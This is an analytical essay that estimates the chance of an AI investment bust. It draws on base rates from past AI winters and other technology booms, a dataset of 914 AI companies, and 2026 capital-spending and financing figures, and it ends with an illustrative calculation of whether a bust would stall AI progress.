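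The reference class problem has long faced anyone who defines probability as frequency in a class. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that it also affects other views of probability. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to say what evidence that belief should rest on. In his view, probabilities are always relative to some condition. If so, "What is the probability that the AI boom will bust?" has no single answer until the speaker adds "given that it is an AI boom", "given that it is a technology boom" or some other description.

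Narrow reference classes contain few cases, so their frequencies are imprecise, even though the narrowest class that fits seems the natural choice. Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, argues that one can often use the precise frequency of a broad class to make a precise estimate for a narrower one, and then reason from that estimate. A forecaster of AI busts would start with the rate for technology booms in general and assume the same rate for AI booms unless there was a reason to expect a difference. This is sensible, but the argument about AI is over whether there is such a reason.

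In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of making many predictions at once but cannot solve the problem of estimating one individual probability. A fund that has rated 5,000 startups can check whether it was too hopeful about robotics companies and adjust its ratings. A person who asks whether this particular boom will bust is making one prediction and can't check it against anything until the answer is known.

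### What the method requires

Planners who use the outside view professionally have worked out what it needs. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps, which he bases on work by Kahneman, Amos Tversky and Dan Lovallo:

1. Find a reference class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Collect credible data on enough of those projects to see how the outcomes were distributed.
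3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg studied transport projects, for which hundreds of past forecasts exist. Adjusted for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7 percent more than planners had forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

The second step doesn't work for AI booms because there are only one or two completed cases, and nobody has assembled complete funding figures for the disputed one. Adding cases means going back to the first step and accepting booms that are less like the present one. Flyvbjerg himself warns that choosing a class is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss extreme outcomes with no precedent.

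He also thinks the method is most useful to people trying something for the first time, because they tend to be the most optimistic. That makes AI a frustrating case, since the people who most need an outside view have the fewest good comparisons.

### Other technology booms

In the essay *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald (2023) compared AI with several other investment booms. He was replying to William Eden, who had argued on Twitter that AI looked like a classic bubble. Grunewald defined a winter as a fall of at least 50 percent in annual global investment in AI and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5 percent.

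For comparison, he found that investment in solar energy fell 24 percent between 2011 and 2013, and that private investment in cryptocurrency companies fell 48 percent between 2018 and 2019. British railway shares lost about 60 percent between 1845 and 1850, although share prices and new investment are different measures. Corporate investment in AI fell 49 percent from 2014 to 2015.

AI investment fell by almost half early in the deep learning boom, and hardly anyone remembers it. A few large acquisitions in one year can cause investment to fall the next year, so a forecaster who defines a winter by a single year's total may count falls that nobody in the field experienced as a winter.

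Readers of the essay raised a similar objection. One pointed out that the collapse of internet shares after 2000 would probably have met Grunewald's definition, yet internet use kept growing. The same reader put the chance of a 50 percent fall in AI investment above 30 percent but doubted that people would think it fair to call such a fall a winter. Grunewald agreed that his definition was permissive and said he had chosen it to be generous to Eden.

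His list is also short, and he picked the cases because people remember them. Railways, solar power and cryptocurrency are famous partly for their crashes. *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, is a more systematic study of 58 technologies, including electric lighting and aviation. Speculative bubbles formed around only some of them. The study concerned whether a bubble forms, so it can't supply a bust rate for booms already under way, but it shows how misleading a list of famous crashes can be.

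Gartner's hype cycle offers far more cases. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the company's annual charts of emerging technologies from 2000 onwards. Of the more than 200 technologies included, he found only a handful that had moved along the curve roughly as the model predicts. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment and then to wide use, and that six in ten of those that disappoint never recover.

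These checks count against the idea that every technology goes through the same cycle, but they rely on a much looser class of cases. Gartner places a technology on its chart by judging expectations, and many of the entries were minor products that never attracted much investment. A forecaster who moves from AI booms to hype-cycle charts goes from two cases to more than 200, but no longer measures a fall in funding.

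### A dataset of 914 AI companies

The separate waves of investment within AI form a class between these extremes. The largest attempt to count them is *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* ("We studied 914 AI companies and came to a new understanding of bubbles"). The Chinese publication Dongcha Beating did the research, and the business site Huxiu published it on 3 December 2026.

The researchers divided AI's 70 years into 15 waves, including expert systems, Lisp machines, computer vision, self-driving cars and large language models. To find the important companies in each wave, they searched industry rankings, stock exchange lists, research reports and databases of failed firms. They then traced each company's funding, valuations, founders and fate, collecting 1,742 funding and valuation events.

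Next, they added up each wave's funding by year, in 2025 dollars. In 84 cases they could compare a wave's funding with its total the year before, and in 14 of these, or one in six, it had fallen by more than half. By the formula used above, a single wave would have a 57 percent chance of such a fall within five years.

Some of the falls were severe. Companies that sold AI for office work raised $5.1 billion in 2021 but averaged less than $0.7 billion a year over the next two years. Self-driving companies raised $11.1 billion in 2021 and $1.7 billion in 2023, a fall of 85 percent. Partway through that fall, in March 2023, Grunewald wrote that he did not think investment in self-driving cars had halved.

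AI as a whole behaved differently. Huxiu cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts global private investment in AI at $145.4 billion in 2021, $104.3 billion in 2023 and $344.7 billion in 2025. The largest annual fall since 2013 was 22 percent, in 2022. The researchers compare this to money changing tables in a casino. Investors leave one wave for the next, so a founder can truthfully say that nobody is investing any more while the field's total grows. The researchers count only one true winter, in the late 1980s, which agrees with Haigh. Attendance at the American association's annual conference fell by 74 percent, from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993.

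A total is steadier than its parts because the parts seldom all collapse at once. If five independent waves each had a one in six chance of halving in a given year, the chance of all five halving that year would be (1/6)⁵, or one in 7,776. But real waves are not independent. Office software, medical AI and self-driving cars all fell after 2021, when interest rates rose and technology shares dropped. The 84 comparisons therefore contain less information than 84 independent ones would.

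The money is also much more concentrated than it was. In the dataset, companies that build the leading general models raised about $1.1 billion in 2022 and $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Investors who lost faith in those companies would have to find another investment of similar size. The researchers combined five signs of overheating, such as how soon companies raise money again and how fast their valuations rise, into an index for the years since 2016. The index was near its average in 2021 and by far its highest in 2026. Forecasters who trust the index have a reason to doubt that the risk is constant.

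The dataset has other weaknesses. The researchers chose companies that mattered in each wave, so it probably misses many obscure failures. They also decided where one wave ended and another began, and merging two waves would have smoothed out some of the falls. In a small wave, one large funding round can double the total in one year and halve it in the next. The dataset mostly covers the deep learning boom, and its coverage of early decades is thin. Of the 188 companies in the database that had been bought, closed or otherwise exited, only 25 had done so by 2009.

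The investment totals also need careful reading, because the AI Index mainly counts venture capital and leaves out most of the state and local government funds that finance Chinese companies. It puts China's share of global private investment in 2025 at 3.6 percent, while Chinese figures show far more money. Venture capital could fall while government funding rises, or the reverse.

Even for the total that never halved, the record is too short to show that a halving is very unlikely, because there have been only about 12 yearly changes since 2013. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/14 for a halving in the next year and 5/18, or about 28 percent, for at least one in the next five. That estimate comes mostly from the rule's assumption that every rate was equally likely at the start. It is close to the 23 percent from the two winters, but the match doesn't confirm it, because both numbers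 mainly reflect how little data there is.

The researchers also collected 239 public promises about AI, dating from 1958 onward, that named a target year. Of the 124 or so they could score, 13 (about 10 percent) were kept on time, five were kept late, 17 were partly kept and 89 have not been kept. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, and 95 concern self-driving cars. The low rate therefore reflects badly on Musk and the self-driving car industry, but it is weaker evidence about AI in general. It supports discounting promised dates, as Muehlhauser's study does. It gives less support to forecasting a bust, because investment in AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2025 while most of these promises remained unkept.

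### The case for the cyclical prior

Someone who expects a bust because booms usually end in one can concede that two cases are too few and that the wider reference classes are loose. They can still argue that people inside a boom judge it so badly that even a rough comparison would improve on their judgment.

Other fields offer good evidence for this. On Kahneman's textbook project, everyone on the team, including the colleague who knew how similar projects had fared, first estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. It took eight more years, and schools rarely used the result. Flyvbjerg also describes an experiment with new college students, who on average expected to do better than 84 percent of their peers. Both groups in the experiment knew their own and their peers' entrance scores, but students who first answered questions about those scores gave ratings 20 percent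 lower, though they were still overconfident.

AI companies have another reason to be optimistic. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which people exaggerate benefits to win money for their own project. Gabriel's account of inventing market forecasts for his Lisp company is an example of the two mixing. The people who know most about today's models often own shares in the companies that make them, and outsiders can't easily tell which of their reasons for optimism are sound.

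A forecaster who looks for differences will always find some. Railways were not software, computers in the 1980s were tiny, and self-driving cars are unusually dangerous when they fail. These objections are fair, but anyone who rejects every comparison for such reasons is left with today's revenue forecasts and enthusiasm, which an outside view is supposed to correct.

One can combine several reference classes instead of choosing one. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) does this for a different question, the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years. It grades classes by how credible and informative they are, gives some less weight, and combines the estimates with a weighted geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the numbers together and taking a root. With equal weights, the 11, 23 and 47 percent in the table combine to about 22 percent. This is a reasonable way to avoid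 relying on a single class, but it adds no new evidence here because the three counts overlap.

The historical counts support only a mild form of the cyclical prior, but they are a good reason to reject a probability close to zero. Grunewald's 5 percent estimate covered roughly seven years. Over that period, the two-winter rate gives 30 percent and Haigh's count gives 14 percent. Grunewald had read the same history and went lower because he thought current systems produced far better results than those of the 1970s and 1980s. He may be right, and total investment had not halved by the end of 2025. But his estimate needs evidence about the present strong enough to cut the base rate to about a third of its value using Haigh's count, or a sixth using the two-winter rate.

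The same numbers are an equally good reason to reject near-certainty. Someone who cites only the two winters and gives a 90 percent chance of a bust within five years is well above the top of the 3 to 60 percent range. The evidence for the outside view is also mostly about people judging their own plans or prospects, who tend to be too hopeful. A columnist who predicts a crash has no project to be hopeful about and may instead be too pessimistic.

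Suppose an investor thinks the chance of a bust within five years is 3 percent, and a critic thinks it is 90 percent. If each gives the 23 percent base rate one-third of the weight and their own judgement two-thirds, the investor's estimate rises to about 10 percent and the critic's falls to about 68 percent. Their estimates are now closer, but they still disagree because they have different views of how the present boom works.

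## Comparing the causes: whether the conditions of past busts hold now

Two busts are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they can still be informative if they had the same cause and that cause is still present. Suppose two footbridges in a county collapse, and engineers find the same faulty bolt in both. Anyone responsible for a third bridge would check its bolts, but if that bridge were welded, the earlier collapses would hardly matter.

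A boom that did not end in a bust helps to identify what causes one. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store a company's records in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, both won their inventors Turing Awards, and startups with close links to universities sold both. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses, so bold ideas and a rush of academic startups can't be enough to cause a bust. In his view, expert systems differed in that customers needed specialists to run them.

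### Six conditions in three periods

The table covers six conditions that people have blamed for the earlier busts or cited to show that this boom is different. For revenue and computing power, a "no" means a bust is more likely.

| Condition | 1970s | Late 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a few sponsors | Yes: ARPA in America, one research council in Britain | Partly: DARPA, but also many companies and investors | Yes: five companies plan up to $828 billion of capital spending |
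| Revenue from working products | Almost none | Some, but far below forecasts | Yes: nearly $27 billion in one quarter at two laboratories, one of which makes large losses |
| Gap between promises and delivery | Wide | Wide | Wide for dated promises, narrow on many tests |
| Specialised hardware exposed to cheaper rivals | Mostly no | Yes: Lisp machines | Partly: chips lose value fast, but models can move to new ones |
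| Methods that fail outside demonstrations | Yes: programs for toy problems | Yes: brittle rules | Partly: weaker on open-ended work |
| Measurable improvement with more computing power | Little | Little for expert systems | Yes |

Before both busts, promises far exceeded results, methods failed outside demonstrations, and faster computers helped little. The last of these conditions has changed most. In the 1970s the combinatorial explosion used up any extra speed, and in the 1980s a faster machine just applied the same incomplete rules more quickly.

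Language models behave differently. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error in predicting text, L, falls as the computing power used to train it, C, increases, roughly according to

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Using ten times as much computing cuts the prediction error by 11 percent (a factor of 10^(−0.05), or 0.89). Investors in expert systems had no comparable way to estimate what a larger budget would achieve. But each further 11 percent reduction takes ten times as much computing as the last, and a lower prediction error does not translate directly into useful work.

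Today's models are less brittle than expert systems, but Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work showed that they are weaker where success is hard to define. Adoption is also limited. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI every day, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Most firms that have adopted AI have yet to reorganise their work around it. Many expert systems failed at a similar stage, when nobody managed the move from building a system to maintaining it. The OECD still thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively.

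The hardware risk has returned in another form. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports an OECD finding that the computing power a dollar buys from the leading AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes a statement by Alphabet that servers generally last six years. At that growth rate, a dollar would buy almost 11 times as much computing power after six years (1.49⁶). Anyone who still owes money on old chips will have to compete with owners of much cheaper computing. As with the Lisp machines, the danger is greater for the owners of the hardware than for the software, which can move to other machines.

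### Who pays for the boom

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, plan to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on lasting assets such as data centres and chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Not all of this capital spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. The first four companies expect to spend nearly three times as much as they did two years earlier (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

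Until recently these companies could easily pay for their investments from their own earnings. Fitzgerald calculates that the first four had $62 billion of free cash flow over the twelve months to September 2026, 70 percent less than a year before. In the third quarter, Microsoft was the only one of the five with any cash left after its investments.

Debt is filling part of the gap. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, expected companies to rely more on borrowing, including loans from private funds. They judged the risks to the economy moderate but thought the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations. By October, Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, reported that long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep obligations off companies' balance sheets were paying for a rising share of the spending. The Bank for International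 Settlements, which serves central banks, published both papers. Huxiu puts AI-related bond issues at more than $680 billion. The largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade (low default risk) bonds rose from under 1 percent in 2024 to about 10 percent in 2026, according to International Monetary Fund (IMF) data reported by The Culled Criterion, an AI-assisted news site, in *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026).

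Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. A chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI laboratory that promises to buy $10 billion of its chips. The laboratory gets computing power and the chipmaker can forecast more revenue, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, describe an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Even if all of this equity and debt went back to the suppliers, another $450 billion would have to come from elsewhere, and the borrowers would still have to repay the debt. If one important laboratory got into financial trouble, its suppliers' revenue forecasts and the value of their investments would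 fall together.

But outside customers do pay large sums. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45 percent more than in the second, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's securities filing. Its adjusted operating margin was 11 percent, though adjusted figures usually leave out some costs. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue grew by nearly half to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its revenue was $3.7 billion in all of 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, when it lost $21 billion (TechSpot, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, 2026).

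Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. The two laboratories' combined revenue was about an eighth of what the four largest spenders invested in the same quarter. This comparison understates the boom's strength, because the cloud companies also sell AI services directly and expect their data centres to earn money for years.

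### How promises escalate

Hans Moravec's account of DARPA in the 1970s is the best-known explanation of how a boom could cause its own bust. He described researchers caught in a "web of increasing exaggeration". Written as steps, the process works like this:

1. A laboratory promises more than it can deliver, because a modest proposal might lose to a bolder one.
2. It delivers something useful, but less than it promised.
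3. Its next proposal can't promise less than the first without admitting failure, so it promises more.
4. The gap grows until the sponsor stops believing the laboratory and cuts its money.

Suppose a laboratory promises 10 units of progress and delivers 6, then promises 12 and delivers 7, then promises 15 and delivers 8. It delivers more each time, but the shortfall grows from 4 to 5 to 7. A sponsor who judges the laboratory by its promises may therefore withdraw even though its results are improving.

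Moravec was describing a few contracts, and the Mansfield Amendment would have pressured DARPA's laboratories even if they had promised nothing. The 1980s partly support his account, since Gabriel and his co-founder invented generous market forecasts for investors and DARPA promised Congress a self-driving vehicle. But the database companies also began with ideas that many people doubted, and they delivered, so exaggeration leads to a bust only when the product also keeps falling short.

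Competition for private capital reproduces the first three steps fairly well. The Huxiu article on a dataset of AI companies describes optimistic timetables as a financing tool that brings in money before the technology is ready, and argues that much research would never have been funded without them. The unkept promises in the dataset have already taken a median of 3.7 times as long as promised, so a three-year goal of this kind is typically still unmet after eleven years. Because the figure covers only unkept promises, it overstates the delay for promises in general.

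Companies also raise their targets. In January 2026 the four largest spenders expected capital spending of just over $640 billion for the year. By October they expected $720 billion to $740 billion, and more in 2027. In the remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Amazon said its cloud business could have a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years. Anthropic's core plan, according to Mowshowitz, is for AI to improve AI. The company warns in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this, which makes it hard to offer investors a slower plan.

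The last step may work differently now. DARPA's managers waited years to see whether a project had succeeded, while investors see sales every quarter. In October, OpenAI put its annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's sales projected over a year) at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Frequent corrections like this could stop a gap from building up for a decade. They could also make many investors leave in the same week, because all the investors see the same figures.

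Failing to deliver on a promise also costs more now. A laboratory that disappointed DARPA lost its next contract. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, and Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, nearly twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If sales stop growing, these companies can't just propose something more modest, as a laboratory could, though some contracts may allow them to delay or renegotiate.

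### The case for expecting another bust

The boom could end badly even if AI succeeds, if it earns money too slowly to repay the people who funded it. Bonds due in 2031 may not be repaid if companies take until 2036 to reorganise their work around AI. Investors could be right about how much the technology will eventually be worth and still lose most of their money.

The concentration of spending adds to the risk of another bust. In the 1980s, DARPA could cut back while many of the companies using expert systems kept expanding. Now a few companies buy the chips, own the data centres and invest in the laboratories that rent them, so a decision by two or three of them to spend less would affect everyone else. Venture investors have also concentrated on AI, which received 82.7 percent of American venture capital in 2026, up from 35.3 percent in 2021, according to Huxiu.

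On this view, paying customers are a weak defence because they may be paying less than the service costs. If OpenAI doubled its prices to cover its spending, some customers would switch to a competitor or use AI less. The missed timetables also suggest that managers should discount the sales forecasts that companies competing for the same capital have made, and on which today's contracts are based.

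Much of this argument doesn't depend on the AI winters, neither of which involved borrowing on anything like this scale. The telecommunications bust after 2000 is the closer precedent, because equipment makers had lent their customers money to buy the equipment. It is a better starting point for someone worried mainly about debt.

### The case that this boom is different

People who reject the comparison can argue that customers now renew AI's funding every month. In the 1970s a few officials could end a laboratory's income, and AI had almost nothing to sell to replace it. Haigh also points out in Communications of the ACM that people in other areas of computing made overoptimistic predictions in the same years. Forecasts for graphics, databases and communication between people by computer eventually came true or proved too modest, so hype alone did not decide what happened to a field.

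Today's methods are also more general. An expert system for ordering computers could not diagnose disease until someone interviewed doctors and wrote new rules. One language model can draft a contract, correct a program and translate a letter, so its owner doesn't necessarily lose the investment if one market fails. A failure in one application, such as self-driving cars, is therefore less likely to end the boom.

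The record of improvement is also much stronger. Investors can now follow scores on tests such as FrontierMath, whereas DARPA and DEC's imitators had to rely on a few demonstrations and success stories. AI systems also now contribute to their own development. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research, and nothing similar happened with expert systems. If this continues, progress per dollar of research spending will keep rising.

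These advantages protect the technology better than they protect its investors, and faster research also makes existing models obsolete sooner. It is still unclear whether improvement on well-specified tasks will extend to work without clear answers. The financial weaknesses of earlier booms are still present, but the technical ones are much less severe, so a crash in investment is more likely than a halt in progress.

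### How a crash could slow progress

The OECD outlook reported by Yicai describes the main way a market downturn could limit AI work. If earnings disappoint investors, share prices fall and borrowing becomes more expensive. Companies then postpone or cancel data centres, which leaves less computing power for developing and using AI. Companies that have offered chips as security can also borrow less as the chips age and lose value. Data centres that are nearly complete would probably still open, so laboratories might not face a shortage for a year or more.

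Suppose a laboratory has been doubling its spending on computing every year, while the computing each dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year. The amount it can buy has then roughly tripled each year (2 × 1.49 = 2.98). If a crash froze its budget, that amount would still grow by 49 percent a year. If the crash permanently halved the budget, the laboratory would buy about a quarter less computing than before the crash in the first year (0.5 × 1.49 = 0.745), but 11 percent more in the second (0.5 × 1.49² = 1.11).

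Tripling the computing for a training run lowers the prediction error by about 5 percent, according to the relation that Kaplan and colleagues found, and increasing it by 49 percent lowers the error by about 2 percent. A frozen budget would therefore slow this source of progress by more than half without stopping it. The example may be too optimistic, since chips would improve more slowly if their makers also had to cut research. It also leaves out better training methods, which could make up some of the loss.

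A bust could also affect research through hiring. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares, so a fall in the share price cuts their pay, and companies short of money stop recruiting. Losses of researchers, like those in the 1990s, take years to repair because researchers take years to train. If AI takes over more of the research, the supply of graduates will matter less, but access to computing will matter more, since automated researchers need computers to run on as well as for their experiments.

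When a company fails, its people and equipment remain. Huxiu found that 60 to 83 percent of the companies that left its dataset in each period were bought or merged. Of the founders of Chinese large language model companies, 22 percent came from companies in an earlier wave of AI, most often computer vision. For companies building AI-controlled robots the figure was 29 percent, and many of these founders had worked on self-driving cars. Self-driving companies raised $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026, more than they raised in 2021, before their funding collapsed. Waymo received 68 percent of the money that investors put into the sector from 2024 to 2026, so the recovery did little for most of its former competitors.

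The internet is the best-known example of progress after a crash, and Senator thinks events justified the boom. Telephone companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt, but the cable remained and later owners could sell its capacity cheaply. While investors were absorbing their losses, the share of American adults with broadband at home rose from 3 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2006, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

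An AI crash would leave behind less durable equipment than the dot-com crash did. Fibre can last for decades, but about 65 percent of Alphabet's recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment with six-year lives. Buildings and power connections last longer. After 2000 the internet spread largely by using existing capacity, and existing AI models could spread the same way, but training a much more capable model may need new and larger data centres. A crash could therefore leave AI more widely used while its best systems improve more slowly.

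Some laboratories could also keep going on their savings. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, before its share sale. That money and the proceeds of the sale would together cover only about a quarter of its computing commitments, so it would need continued sales or more capital to pay for the rest.

### A worked adjustment

A forecaster can keep investment and capability apart by estimating them in two steps. The calculation is

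P(bust causes plateau) = P(bust) × P(plateau caused by the bust, given a bust).

The first number is the 23 percent chance of a bust within five years, taken from the two-winter count. The second depends on the definition of a plateau, which here means two years in which the best models hardly improve on an agreed set of tests. A bust would cause a plateau only if it passed through three stages: leading laboratories lost much of their computing budget, the shortage lasted at least two years, and neither better methods nor other sponsors could make up for it. Each percentage in the table assumes that the previous stages have happened. All the inputs are illustrative, including the 23 percent, which comes from only two cases.

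| Illustrative view | Budgets fall | Shortage lasts | Nothing compensates | Plateau, given a bust | Bust that causes a plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is resilient | 40% | 40% | 30% | 5% | 1% |
| Middle view | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% | 4% |
| Progress depends on investment | 90% | 80% | 80% | 58% | 13% |

On the middle view, the chance that a bust happens within five years and leads to a plateau is 0.23 × 0.18, or about 4 percent. Treating the 23 percent chance of a bust as the chance that AI will stop improving therefore overstates that risk more than fivefold. Even on the most pessimistic view in the table, the risk is little more than half of 23 percent.

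Progress could also stall for technical reasons while money remained plentiful, so the total chance of a plateau is higher than 4 percent. If technical obstacles added an independent 10 percent chance, also an illustrative figure, the total would be 1 − (0.96 × 0.90), or about 14 percent. Most of that would come from the technical obstacles, and the history of funding offers little evidence about them.

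Using the other counts of past busts, 11 and 47 percent, would change the middle result to about 2 or 8 percent. The result ranges from 1 to 13 percent depending on what is assumed to follow a bust. Knowing how laboratories would respond to losing money would therefore improve this forecast more than settling whether there was a winter in the 1970s.
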